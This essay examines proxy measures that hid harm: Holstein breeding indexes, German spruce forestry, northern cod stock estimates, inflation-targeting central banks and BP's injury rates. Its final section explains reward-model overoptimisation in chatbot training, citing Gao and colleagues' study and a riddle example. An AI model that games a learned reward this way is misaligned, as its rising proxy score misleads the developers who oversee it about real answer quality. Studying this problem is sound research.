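|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1994 | 74% | 26% | 0 | 0 |
| 2000 | 62% | 23% | 15% | 0 |
| 2003 | 55% | 20% | 14% | 11% |

Farmers cull cows that fail to conceive, so cows that last longer are usually more fertile, and selecting for longevity helped fertility before the index gave it a weight of its own. The genetic decline in Holstein fertility had almost stopped by the late 1990s, at least under the old model, but a bull's score on the 2000 index had no correlation with his daughters' fertility. Giving fertility a weight of 7 per cent in 2003 raised that correlation to 0.15. VanRaden expected this change to make the pregnancy rate rise by one percentage point a decade instead of falling by one. He also expected slightly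 slower progress in yield and extra genetic progress worth about $5 million a year nationally, though part of that would come from new weights on the old traits. By this reckoning, breeders who looked only at yield had been losing money themselves, so the decline in fertility was a side effect but mostly not an externality.

The proportion of Holsteins that conceived at their first insemination fell from 34 per cent in 1996 to 27 per cent in 2001, then rose to 32 per cent in 2007 and 38 per cent in 2020. In Ag Proud's *Genetic tools have reversed cow fertility decline*, a CDCB geneticist credits the broader index together with better housing, feed and breeding routines, and notes that milk yield kept rising at the same time. Breeders could therefore improve both traits despite the negative genetic correlation between them. As long as *r* is not close to −1, some bulls carry good genes for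 both, and breeders can identify them with an index that rewards both.

Many farmers now use hormones to bring cows into heat together, so that they can inseminate them on a fixed day. This partly answers Freeman's question about new techniques, but it makes the calving interval harder to interpret as a measure of fertility. In 2006, herds that clearly used the method inseminated their cows 18 days sooner than other herds and had calving intervals 7 days shorter, though slightly fewer of their cows conceived at the first attempt. A farmer who watched only the calving interval would have concluded that fertility had improved, although each insemination was slightly less likely to succeed.

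### The Nordic comparison

Sweden introduced a Total Merit Index for dairy cattle in 1975. It covered 13 traits, according to Lindhe (1999) in *Selection indices for dairy cattle including fitness traits*, though VanRaden counts 12. Lindhé and Philipsson (2018), in *The Scandinavian experience of including reproductive traits in Breeding Programmes*, confirm that the index included female fertility from the start, 28 years before the United States included it. VanRaden found no national index outside Scandinavia with any health trait before 1994. Norway, Sweden and Finland also had systematic records of cattle disease before 1985. American and Nordic geneticists had access to much the same science, so the difference between their indexes is evidence that the United States delayed by choice.

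Nordic farmers do not appear to have lost much milk by including health traits early. British Cattle Breeders Club's *The successful balance between health and production* gives average yields of 9,740 kilograms per cow in Sweden and 9,705 in Denmark, against 8,430 in England and Wales. The article promotes the present Nordic index, which gives about half its weight to health and fertility, and its figures mix breeds, climates and feeding systems. Norway, which also counted health traits early, averages only 7,377 kilograms. The comparison shows that high yields are possible with a broad index, but it cannot be used to measure the index's effect.

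Nordic breeders started measuring fertility and including it in their breeding index early, but they still had to get its weight and the statistical model right. Eriksson, Fikse and colleagues, at the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences, noted that poor fertility was still one of the most common reasons for culling cows in Sweden. They cite a 2011 simulation in which fertility would get worse under the weights then in use. A trait can be in the index but have too little weight to offset the effect of the genetic correlation. Other Swedish work found that geneticists may miss an unfavourable trend if they evaluate fertility separately from milk.

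### Spruce plantations in Germany

The political scientist James Scott opened his book *Seeing Like a State* (1998) with German forestry, and many writers on measurement have repeated the story. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted a steady income from state forests. Their assistants sorted the trees by size, and the officials used tables for a standard tree to estimate how much timber a forest held. Over the following decades, foresters remade many woods to suit this calculation, replacing mixed woodland with rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, all of the same age.

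Scott's account of the effect on yield relied on the Bavarian forester Richard Plochmann, who had lectured on the subject in Oregon in 1968. Plochmann said that many pure spruce stands grew excellently in the first generation but much less well in the second, and that the harm took about a century to show clearly. He put the loss at 20 to 30 per cent of production over two or three generations. He and Scott argue that the first spruces drew on soil that a mixed forest had built up, so the timber figures stayed good while the soil became less fertile. Spruce needles rot slowly and retain their nutrients, which left less for later trees.

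The story has become tidier in retelling. *How central planning ruined forests* (2025), a blog post that quotes Timothy Farrington's review of Scott's last book, says the forests withered "a few decades on". Spruce takes around 80 years or more to reach harvest in Germany, so a second generation could not have failed that quickly. Scott took his yield figures from Plochmann, so their accounts amount to one piece of evidence.

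Historians of forestry dispute how much of Germany the story describes and who failed to see the harm. A good deal of German woodland never became spruce plantation. Villages and peasants owned much of it and kept mixed or coppiced woods, and even in the 2012 national inventory spruce covered only about a quarter of the forest area. Some foresters also opposed monocultures from early on, but histories that concentrate on those who wanted uniform stands leave them out. The historian Richard Hölzl has traced warnings about disease and impoverished soil to the 1880s, and in 1886 the Munich professor Karl Gayer published a book in favour of mixed forest.

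The cause of the poor second crops is also less certain than Scott's version suggests. For centuries farmers had grazed animals in the woods and raked up fallen leaves for bedding, which removed nutrients. Foresters often chose spruce or pine because little else would grow on the soil that remained. Some of the exhaustion blamed on the plantations may therefore predate them. The choice of site mattered as well as the number of species. Oosthoek and Hölzl's *Managing Northern Europe's Forests* describes the natural vegetation south of the northern conifer belt as mostly mixed deciduous woodland, so lowland spruce was growing where it would not have grown naturally. German spruce stands also grew faster during the twentieth century, probably because of a warmer climate and nitrogen from the air. This rules out a general decline, though it does not disprove Plochmann's account of particular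 sites.

Even a forester who knew about the soil might not have acted, because a loss so far in the future is worth little at planting. Suppose each crop is worth £1,000 at harvest, harvests come after 80 and 160 years, and pure spruce reduces the value of the second by a quarter. At 3 per cent interest, the £250 loss is worth about £2.20 in the year of planting, while the whole first crop is worth about £94. For a forester who accepts that interest rate, planting spruce would pay if it raised the value of the first harvest by 2.4 per cent. Nineteenth-century German foresters argued over calculations of this kind.

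The villagers knew as soon as they lost the old woods that a uniform plantation gave them less grazing, fodder, firewood and food. Officials could see this externality and chose to disregard it. The damage to the soil comes closest to being a harm that people noticed only when yield fell. Some foresters recognised it in the 1880s, when the earliest plantations were reaching maturity, but the profession as a whole took longer.

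Monocultures have shown another weakness in recent years. For a *Science* article, reproduced in part in Organikos' *The New Forestry In Germany* (2022), Gabriel Popkin visited a couple who had bought nearly 500 hectares of forest in eastern Germany in 2002. Tall Norway spruce had covered one of their hillsides four years before his visit, but now the trees were gone and brambles had overgrown it. Popkin attributes the dieback to climate change, and beech woods have suffered in the same droughts. But a pest that attacks one species can spread easily through a forest that contains little else, and figures for annual timber growth don't show that risk.

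### Northern cod and the catch rate

The cod off Labrador and north-eastern Newfoundland supported a fishery for nearly five centuries. Foreign trawlers greatly reduced the stock in the 1960s, and in 1977 Canada took control of the waters out to 200 miles. Government scientists then estimated the size of the stock each year, and ministers set a quota that was supposed to let it grow. In July 1992 the fisheries minister, John Crosbie, closed the fishery because there were hardly any cod left.

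One of the scientists' main sources was the trawlers' catch rate, the weight of fish caught per hour of fishing. This rate would fall with the stock if trawlers fished at random, but skippers go where the fish are. Cod gather in dense shoals, and as the stock shrinks the survivors draw together in the best areas, where skippers with sonar can find them. The catch rate can therefore stay high while the total number of fish falls. Skippers also learn and buy better nets and instruments, which raises the rate further.

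Fisheries scientists describe this by making the catch rate proportional to the stock raised to some power. If the power is 1, an 80 per cent fall in the stock lowers the catch rate by 80 per cent. If the power is 0.3, the same fall lowers the catch rate by only 38 per cent, because 0.2 to the power 0.3 is about 0.62. If managers assume that the catch rate is proportional to the stock itself, and set a quota of one fifth of the stock they think they have, their error grows as the stock shrinks.

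| True stock | Catch rate | Quota | Share of the true stock taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 50 | 81 | 16 | 32% |
| 20 | 62 | 12 | 62% |
| 10 | 50 | 10 | 100% |

The managers in this example reduce the quota at every step and believe they are being careful. By the time the stock is down to a tenth, the quota is large enough to take every fish. The real managers had other information and did not follow so simple a rule, but Atlantic cod came under the same kind of fishing pressure. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman (1996), in *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic*, studied 20 stocks and found that deaths from fishing were very high in the years before the stocks collapsed.

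The main rival explanation was that too few young fish had survived to replace the old, perhaps because the water was unusually cold. The same three biologists tested it in *Why do fish stocks collapse?* (1997), using the six Canadian cod populations that had collapsed by 1993. The generations that should have supplied most of the spawning fish at the time of the collapse had started out no smaller than earlier ones. The data would almost certainly have revealed a general reduction of 20 per cent. This is strong evidence against a shortage of young fish as the cause, but not against the view, which other scientists have continued to defend, that cold water or scarce food killed more adults.

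Canada had a second measure of cod abundance that did not depend on the fleet. Each autumn a research vessel trawled at randomly chosen places, including places where skippers would not have fished. When cod withdraw into a smaller area, more of the survey's trawls come up empty and its average catch falls. During the 1980s the survey results were less hopeful than the trawlers' catch rates, but they were erratic, because a few large hauls could change the result for a year. The 1986 figure was exceptionally high. For several years the scientists compromised between the two sources, so the fleet's catch rates offset much of the warning from the survey.

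Inshore fishers had reason to doubt the government's estimates of the cod stock, because their catches declined from the early 1980s while the trawlers were doing well. They worked from small boats near the coast, and many used fixed traps, which catch only the fish that swim to them. In 1986 their association commissioned biologists at Memorial University in Newfoundland to review the estimates, and they concluded that the government was overestimating the stock. An official task group looked into the complaint the next year and put most weight on environmental causes, particularly cold water that might have kept cod away from the coast. This was a reasonable idea, since inshore catches do vary with temperature. It also allowed officials to accept that the fishers were catching less without accepting the fishers' explanation.

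In 1989, with more years of data, the government's scientists found that the stock had grown much less than they had believed and that the fleet had been taking about twice the intended share. Keeping to the original policy would have meant a quota of about 125,000 tonnes, but ministers set it at 235,000. In 1990 an independent panel led by Leslie Harris, the president of Memorial University, called for large cuts in fishing, and the government made smaller ones. The trawlers' catches collapsed only in the last year or so before the closure.

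Officials first discounted the evidence of harm to the cod, preferring another explanation for the inshore catches. Ministers later discounted it even though they had their own scientists' revised estimate. The harm showed first in the inshore fishers' losses, then in an independent measure, and last in the trawlers' own catch rate. Poor measurement explains much of what happened before 1989, but it cannot explain the three years after.

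*Unnatural Disaster* (2000), by the Canadian advocacy group Probe International, blames politics for the collapse and argues that the government could have avoided it. Some of its evidence also explains why ministers hesitated. It cites an auditor's finding that 83 per cent of Newfoundland's fishermen had not finished secondary school, so few had other work to go to. It also quotes Crosbie on what was at stake: "Cod was the reason why Newfoundland was settled". Cutting the quota would have put people out of work that year, while the damage from leaving it high was uncertain and lay in the future. The closure put some 30,000 people out of work, and the government did not lift it until 2024.

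## Central banks and oil companies that relied on one number

By 1989 Canada's ministers had a better estimate of the cod stock, but they discounted it. Many central banks made a more principled choice in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. They set interest rates to keep inflation close to a target, and leading economists advised them to ignore a boom in share or house prices unless it was likely to change inflation. The oil company BP had much weaker grounds for judging the safety of its refineries largely by how often workers were hurt.

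### The case for watching only inflation

In *Monetary Policy and Asset Price Volatility* (1999), Ben Bernanke and Mark Gertler argued that central banks should respond to asset prices only as far as these signal a change in expected inflation. Bernanke, then a professor at Princeton, later chaired the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014. They accepted that crashes do harm. A crash reduces the value of what firms and households can offer as security for a loan, so lenders hold back, spending falls, and asset prices may fall again. A boom has the opposite effect, raising spending and then inflation. A central bank that reacts strongly to expected inflation will therefore already raise interest rates in most booms and cut them in most crashes. To do more, it would have to know how much of a rise in asset prices was justified, which they thought nearly impossible, and trying to prick a bubble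 could start a panic.

They tested the argument in a small mathematical model of an economy. The price of shares was their fundamental value, based on expected dividends, plus a bubble. In each period the bubble had an even chance of bursting, and if it survived it roughly doubled. In the main simulation it started at 1 per cent of the fundamental value, lasted five periods and reached about 16 per cent. Households spent about four cents more for each extra dollar of share wealth, but the bubble had a larger effect through firms, which could borrow more cheaply because their balance sheets looked stronger.

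The central bank in the model set its interest rate by the rule

*r* = *r*₀ + β × (expected inflation) + ξ × log(*S*/*S*₀)

where *r*₀ is the normal rate, *S* is the price of shares in the previous period and *S*₀ is their normal price. With β at 1.01 the bank barely keeps up with inflation, and with β at 2 it reacts strongly. Setting ξ at 0.1 means that a 10 per cent rise in shares adds about one percentage point to the interest rate. Bernanke and Gertler compared how much output (relative to what the economy could sustain) and inflation varied under each rule when bubbles struck.

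| Response to inflation (β) | Response to shares (ξ) | Variance of output | Variance of inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0 | 2.2 | 9.7 |
| 1.01 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 120.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Responding strongly to inflation and not at all to share prices gave the best result. Responding weakly to inflation while also responding to share prices gave the worst. In that case, investors expected higher interest rates, which lowered the fundamental value of shares so much that output fell during the boom.

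Bernanke and Gertler's second paper, *Should Central Banks Respond to Movements in Asset Prices?* (2001), averaged the results over many random bubbles and changes in productivity. When output and inflation mattered equally, the best rule they found again gave share prices no weight. Adding share prices to a rule based only on inflation reduced the variability of output from 0.80 to 0.58 but raised the variability of inflation from 0.64 to 2.89.

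Stephen Cecchetti and colleagues had used the same model in 2000 and reached the opposite conclusion. As the San Francisco Fed's *Should the Fed React to the Stock Market?* explains, they found that a central bank does better if it raises rates in response to temporary bubbles. Bernanke and Gertler replied that Cecchetti's team had designed their rule for a single bubble lasting exactly five periods. Such a rule is ideal only if the central bank knows that the boom is a bubble and when it will burst.

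The model assumed that bubbles arrive by chance, so even a very low interest rate could not make one more likely. This assumption made watching inflation alone look safer than it may be. Bernanke and Gertler acknowledged that it was a deficiency of the research so far, and said they expected stable inflation to make financial panics rarer. The model also contained no banks that could fail.

### Warnings from Basel

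Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Swiss-based institution that serves central banks, thought that stable inflation could have the opposite effect. *Asset prices, financial and monetary stability* (Borio and Lowe, 2002) argued that dangerous levels of debt can build up while inflation is low. Rising productivity holds prices down and also makes lenders and investors optimistic. And once people trust the central bank to control inflation, firms and workers are slower to raise prices and wages, so excess demand may appear first in credit and property. The central bank then sees no reason to raise rates, and the boom continues. As with the borrower whose new loans kept his bank balance at zero while his debt grew, holding the visible number steady removes a warning.

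Borio and Lowe also proposed measuring how far the ratio of private credit to national income stood above its trend, and tested this in 34 countries using only the data available at each date. A gap of four percentage points or more flagged 79 per cent of 38 banking crises within a year, but gave a false alarm about 18 per cent of the time. In 1,000 years of national records containing 38 crises, that would mean about 30 crises flagged and 170 false alarms. When they also required share prices to be 40 per cent above trend, false alarms fell below 5 per cent, but the test flagged only 42 per cent of crises. Some of these successes would have been no use to a policymaker, because a signal in the year of the crisis itself counted as a success.

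They wanted regulators to focus more on the financial system as a whole, and central banks to raise rates occasionally when credit and asset prices were both unusually high. They conceded that it would be hard to judge how much to raise rates, and that the public might not forgive a central bank for slowing a healthy economy. But they thought that mistakenly restraining a sound boom would do much less harm than ignoring an unsound one.

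Borio and White (2004), in *Whither monetary and financial stability?*, had made a similar argument to central bankers at the Federal Reserve's annual gathering in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August 2003. They warned that freer financial markets, combined with interest rates that responded only to near-term inflation, might let debts grow further before anything checked them. *Monetary Policy and Asset Prices*, a 2003 paper for the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress, also described the argument that stable economies lead to financial excess. Policymakers therefore knew of the idea several years before the crisis.

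### What the crisis showed

American consumer prices rose by between 2 and 3.5 per cent a year from 2003 to 2007, while house prices and mortgage debt climbed to levels that borrowers could not sustain. Credit markets began to seize up in August 2007, and unemployment eventually reached 10 per cent. Inflation was still a poor guide after the crisis began. In July 2008, seven months into the recession, American prices were 5.6 per cent higher than a year earlier, mainly because of oil. The European Central Bank raised its interest rate that month. Central banks that target inflation are supposed to disregard temporary jumps in oil prices, but the inflation rate was no help in predicting the failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers that September.

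The crisis disproved the hope that stable prices would be enough to keep the financial system stable. It also weakened the case for Bernanke and Gertler's view that past crashes had done lasting damage only where monetary policy failed to respond or made matters worse. The Federal Reserve cut its rate from 5.25 per cent almost to zero in 15 months, but the recession was still the worst since the 1930s.

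Higher interest rates would not necessarily have prevented the 2008 financial crisis. The Federal Reserve had raised its rate from 1 to 5.25 per cent between 2004 and 2006. Bernanke and Gertler had written in 1999 that monetary policy could not contain booms by itself, and that countries needed sound regulation to limit the risks banks took. A defender of inflation targeting can reasonably say that regulators failed to do their part.

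### What it costs to restrain credit with interest rates

Economists say a central bank is *leaning against the wind* when it sets interest rates higher than inflation and unemployment justify, in order to restrain credit. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Leaning Against the Wind* (2016), Lars Svensson tried to work out whether this policy does more good than harm. He had been a deputy governor of Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, until 2013, and had opposed its high interest rates.

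In Svensson's benchmark, a rate one percentage point higher for a year raises unemployment by about half a point after 18 months to two years. A crisis raises unemployment by five points, and the chance of being in one at any given time is about 6 per cent. Higher rates slow the growth of debt, which past data link to crises, but even on an assumption that favours leaning, they reduce the chance of being in a crisis by at most 0.2 percentage points, after about four years. He measures harm by the square of the gap between actual and sustainable unemployment, so a large gap counts for much more than several small ones. The table below simplifies his calculation by putting the largest effects in the same quarter.

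| | Normal rate | Rate one point higher |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment gap without a crisis | 0 | 0.5 |
| Unemployment gap in a crisis | 5 | 5.5 |
| Chance of being in a crisis | 6% | 5.8% |
| Expected squared gap | 1.50 | 1.99 |

More than half of the harm comes from the larger unemployment gap in a crisis, which earlier studies had left out. A crisis does more damage when high rates have already weakened the economy. Svensson adds that if interest rates cannot change the amount of debt in the long run, slower borrowing now means faster borrowing later, which only postpones the risk of a crisis. He also finds, unexpectedly, that weak regulation makes leaning even less worthwhile, because it makes crises more likely or more severe, and so makes it more important not to enter one with high unemployment.

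Critics disputed several of these assumptions. Andrew Filardo and Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, and separately François Gourio and colleagues, assumed that a crisis does the same extra harm whatever state the economy is in, and found that some leaning was worthwhile. Svensson replied that the best amount of leaning in such models is tiny, and so is the benefit. The BIS objected that he had considered a single rise in rates, not a policy of restraint throughout a boom. He answered that he had also worked out the best policy, which was to keep rates slightly lower than normal.

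Adrian and Liang (2016), in *Monetary Policy, Financial Conditions, and Financial Stability*, argued that low rates also encourage banks and investors to take more risk, and that allowing for this could significantly change the result. They suggested, for example, that a one-point rise in rates might reduce the probability of a crisis by a full point. Svensson (2017), replying on the economics website VoxEU, calculated that for leaning to break even, the effect of credit on the probability of a crisis would have to be about six times the best available estimate, or 13 standard errors above it. The strength of this answer depends on the model being right, because a standard error measures only the uncertainty within a model. This model rests on a correlation between debt and crises, which are rather rare, and Svensson himself points out that debt may only stand in for the real causes, such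 as careless lending.

Other calculations have mostly agreed with his. Money and Banking's *Monetary Policy and Financial Stability* (2016) describes an extreme case, examined by staff at the International Monetary Fund, in which the benefits exceeded the costs by about 18 per cent. The staff assumed an unusually severe crisis and used the largest effect on crisis risk they could find in the literature. *Leaning Against the Wind*, by Brando-Marques, Gelos and colleagues, compares policies by their effect on the whole range of possible growth and inflation. It finds a net loss from raising interest rates but a net gain from tighter financial regulation.

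Raising rates may even bring on the crisis. Schularick, ter Steege and Ward (2021), in *Leaning against the Wind and Crisis Risk*, studied financial booms in advanced economies since the nineteenth century and found that discretionary rate rises during a boom were more likely to trigger a crisis than to prevent one. Jiménez, Kuvshinov and colleagues (2026), in *Monetary Policy, Inflation, and Crises*, explain that long periods of falling rates encouraged risky lending, and later increases caused losses on those loans. In 150 years of data from 17 countries, the typical banking crisis followed about five years of falling rates and then three years of rising ones. When this pattern coincided with a boom in credit and asset prices, a crisis followed within three years in 36 per cent of cases, compared with about 10 per cent when only the pattern or only the boom was present.

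These findings support the BIS economists' account of how booms begin and Svensson's view that trying to end them by raising interest rates is dangerous. They don't settle whether central banks should avoid such long periods of low rates, which would also mean accepting higher unemployment or lower inflation at the time.

### Separate tools for financial stability

Most countries have avoided the dilemma by using separate tools for financial stability, such as limits on mortgages and requirements that banks fund themselves with more of their shareholders' money. Svensson (2018), in *Monetary Policy and Macroprudential Policy*, estimates that if banks had capital equal to 20 per cent of their risk-weighted assets, the chance of being in a crisis would fall from about 6 to 1.2 per cent. He infers this from a finding that such a buffer would have covered the losses in about 80 per cent of past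 banking crises in rich countries. The inference is optimistic, because a bank can lose its depositors' confidence before its capital runs out, and the calculation omits any cost of more expensive loans. Even so, the estimated effect is so much larger than that of a rate rise that higher capital is probably the more effective of the two.

In Britain, one committee of the Bank of England sets interest rates and another oversees financial stability, with some members in common. In 2013 the interest-rate committee promised to keep rates low until unemployment fell to 7 per cent, unless the stability committee judged that this threatened financial stability in a way that regulators could not contain. Sweden gave the new tools for financial stability to its financial regulator rather than its central bank, the Riksbank. The Riksbank had been keeping interest rates higher to restrain household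 debt, but abandoned that policy in 2014.

Central banks still aim their interest rates at inflation, while other officials now have the job of watching what the inflation rate does not measure. The European Central Bank's current strategy keeps price stability as the primary objective and takes other considerations into account only where they do not compromise it (ECB, 2025). Newsquawk's *ECB Paper* summarises a later statement in which the bank's Governing Council called risks to financial stability elevated and asked national regulators to keep banks resilient.

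### Why injury rates reveal little about explosions

American employers calculate their injury rate as the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. A refinery with 2,000 full-time workers and 20 injuries in a year therefore has a rate of about 1. It might halve that rate by buying better gloves and repairing its handrails, and its workers would be safer, but neither change would fix a corroded pipe or a broken alarm. Engineers distinguish *personal safety*, which covers falls, cuts and similar accidents, from *process safety*, which means keeping dangerous substances under control inside the equipment.

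Major explosions are also too rare to show up in an annual rate. A refinery with a one in ten chance of an explosion each year has a 35 per cent chance of going ten years without one. At a refinery with a one in a hundred chance, the figure is 90 per cent. Ten years without an explosion is therefore only weak evidence that a refinery is the safer kind, and one year is almost no evidence.

Many managers nevertheless believed that fewer small accidents meant fewer large ones. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance investigator, who estimated in 1931 that for every serious injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Preventing small accidents prevents large ones if they have the same causes, as minor and serious falls from ladders do, but an overfilled tank has different causes.

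BP had reason to know before 2005 that its injury figures were a poor guide to major hazards. The British safety regulator had warned of this in its 2003 report on three serious incidents, none fatal, at BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000. The regulator also said that the company needed separate indicators for major hazards.

### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005 workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a 170-foot tower that separated components of petrol. For about three hours they pumped liquid in without letting any out. The level gauge covered only the bottom of the tower. By early afternoon the liquid was about 158 feet deep, but the gauge showed about 8 feet and falling, and a separate high-level alarm failed to sound. Liquid overflowed and escaped through a vent stack that opened straight into the air, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring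 another 180. All the dead were contractors in or near temporary trailers close to the stack, and some had just come back from a lunch to celebrate a month without a lost-time injury.

The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, reported in March 2007 that the refinery's injury rate in 2004 had been the lowest in its history, although three workers died there that year. The rate counted a death the same as a cut that needed stitches. The board concluded that the low rate had given managers a false picture of process safety. It also blamed years of spending cuts, including a demand for a 25 per cent reduction after BP took over the refinery's previous owner in 1999. Cost targets made up half of the site's bonus scheme, while safety, measured by the injury rate, made up only a tenth. Multitask theory would predict neglect of maintenance under such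 a scheme.

An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, had reported two months earlier. BP had set it up at the board's urging to examine safety at all five of its American refineries, but not to investigate the causes of the explosion. The panel found that BP had made real progress on personal safety but had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that process safety was acceptable. It found weaknesses in process safety at all five refineries.

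People at Texas City had noticed the danger. The tower had overfilled on most of its start-ups in the previous five years. Two months before the explosion, consultants hired by the site's manager reported that workers had an exceptional fear of a catastrophe. The refinery's safety plan for 2005 warned that someone was likely to be killed there within 12 to 18 months. But the low injury rate gave senior managers further away a reason to believe that things were going well.

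The refinery's maintenance suffered mainly because managers were trying to cut costs. Cost, rather than the injury rate, was the proxy they optimised. The injury rate made the consequences harder to see from head office.

### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

On 20 April 2010 the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon* was finishing an exploratory well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. Transocean owned the rig and supplied most of the crew. The rig had gone seven years without a lost-time accident, and executives from both companies were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew. That evening oil and gas burst up the well and exploded. Eleven workers died, and the well leaked for 87 days. The US government estimated that 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped.

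A few hours earlier the crew had tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding. They lowered the pressure inside and watched whether it rose again, which would mean oil or gas was getting in. On the drill pipe it rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch. They then checked a narrower pipe leading into the same well, saw no flow from it, and accepted this as a pass. The national commission that investigated the disaster found that they had explained away the drill pipe reading with a theory that made no physical sense. The commission traced the blowout to a series of such misjudgements and to poor management by BP, Transocean and Halliburton, which supplied the cement.

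A good injury record may have affected what managers looked for, though it did not cause any of these errors. The visiting executives asked about hazards such as slips and falling objects while the critical test was going on. The Chemical Safety Board later concluded that both companies had continued to concentrate on personal safety offshore, despite Texas City. In 2011 Transocean told its shareholders that 2010 had been its best year ever for safety, based on its injury rate and a related measure, and awarded executives bonuses partly on that basis. Nine of the eleven people killed had worked for Transocean. After a public outcry, the executives gave their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

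### Indicators of process safety

A 2006 guide to process-safety indicators from British regulators advises companies to list the barriers that prevent a disaster, such as alarms and relief valves, and to choose two measures for each. One records whether staff do the necessary work, for example the share of alarm tests they complete on time. The other records failures, such as the number of times an alarm did not sound. At Texas City, a count of failures such as start-ups in which the tower overfilled would have been a warning.

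In the United States the Chemical Safety Board asked the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, to write a common standard. The institute published it in April 2010, the month of the Deepwater Horizon disaster, though it covered refineries and chemical plants, not drilling. It has four tiers:

- Tier 1 counts the most serious leaks and other releases of material.
- Tier 2 counts smaller releases.
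- Tier 3 counts occasions when a safety system had to act or a process went outside its limits.
- Tier 4 covers routine work such as inspections and training.

Companies report the first two publicly but mostly keep the others private. This limits what outsiders can learn, because serious releases are rare at any one site. If a refinery's true rate of serious releases doubles from one a year to two, it still has a 14 per cent chance of recording none in the following year.

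BP reported 74 Tier 1 events in 2011, 43 in 2012 and 20 in 2013. This fall does not show that the indicators worked, because during those years BP also changed its management and maintenance and sold many assets, including the Texas City refinery. The better figures also did not rule out another disaster. In September 2022, a fire at a refinery that BP ran in Ohio killed two workers.

The strongest argument for the indicators is that they record what happens earlier in the chain of events leading to an explosion. There is little evidence so far that adopting them reduces explosions, and it would be hard to get, because explosions are rare and companies that adopt indicators usually make other changes too. Managers can also game the indicators, and a technician who has to test 50 alarms by Friday can tick all 50 boxes without testing them properly.

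### A reasoned policy and a misread number

Central bankers who aimed only at inflation knew that it did not measure the health of banks. They had published their reasons, which other economists could challenge, and much of the later evidence has supported their reluctance to raise interest rates to restrain booms. But they relied too much on regulators and on the calming effect of stable prices. BP's managers made the simpler mistake of taking the injury rate, a reasonably accurate measure of injuries, as evidence about explosions. In Neth's terms, they treated a subset proxy as if it were a correlated one.

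In both cases, people who saw the danger before the disaster lacked the power to act on it. The BIS economists had an indicator with known error rates, and workers at Texas City knew the equipment firsthand. The central bankers could at least answer that the indicator gave many false alarms, and that acting on every one would have put people out of work needlessly. BP could have replaced the vent stack at Texas City without any comparable sacrifice.

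The evidence about BP is also weaker than it looks, because investigators write reports only after something has gone wrong. Suppose 60 of 100 refineries judge their safety by injury rates, and five of the 100 explode for unrelated reasons. Investigators would probably find misplaced faith in injury rates at about three of the five, and they would make it sound like a cause in each report. They would not visit the other 57 refineries that relied on the same number and never exploded. Hindsight also makes a warning like the one in the 2005 safety plan stand out once people have died, but other plants may have filed similar warnings that were not followed by an accident.

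The Baker Panel avoided part of this difficulty by examining four refineries that had not had such an explosion, but they all belonged to BP. Research on financial crises has a better basis for comparison. Borio and Lowe counted the booms that ended harmlessly as well as those that ended in a crash, so they could say how often their gauge was wrong.

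## AI systems in training and in use

AI researchers can come close to testing what caused a harm by repeating a training run with one setting changed. No such test was possible at Texas City, where nobody could restart the tower under a different bonus scheme to see whether it would still explode. Companies also release AI products to millions of people at once, so the discovery of a harm can sometimes be dated to the day.

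### Training against a learned score

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which are programs that write text in reply to a request. Developers want answers that people judge to be good, but asking people to rate every answer during training would be too slow. So they pay people to compare some pairs of answers, and train a second program, the *reward model*, to predict which answer a person would prefer. They then train the chatbot on the reward model's scores, which are a proxy for people's judgement.

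Developers already knew that too much of this training could end in nonsense. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed more human ratings than they could afford, so they used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and compared 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons. Then they optimised a chatbot for a smaller model's score while tracking the gold score.

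They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the chatbot writes *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the training changes the chatbot itself so that it gives high-scoring answers more often. For both methods they calculated *d*, the distance between the optimised chatbot's answers and the original's. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) If the original chatbot's gold score counts as zero, the gold score *R* followed these curves:

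Best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. Roughly, α sets how quickly the answers improve at first and β how strongly overoptimisation worsens them. With best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-*n* formula using data with *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted the gold score for *n* up to 60,000.

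The proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell, so anyone who watched only the proxy would have seen steady progress. In one example from Gao and colleagues, a chatbot had to answer the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When it could choose from 10 answers, it picked "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. With 100 to choose from, it picked a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. With 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which scored 0.55 on the gold model, higher than the sponge. Single questions follow the average curve only loosely, but the pothole score is also a reminder that the gold model is itself a proxy. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, because their setup leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really want.

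Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a reward model was hardly better than chance. A larger chatbot gained less from the training but did not overoptimise sooner. Under some simplifying assumptions, if developers collected new ratings and retrained the reward model *k* times along the way, the final gold score would be higher by β*d* log *k*. Frequent checks against the true objective therefore help most where β is large, because overoptimisation does most harm there.

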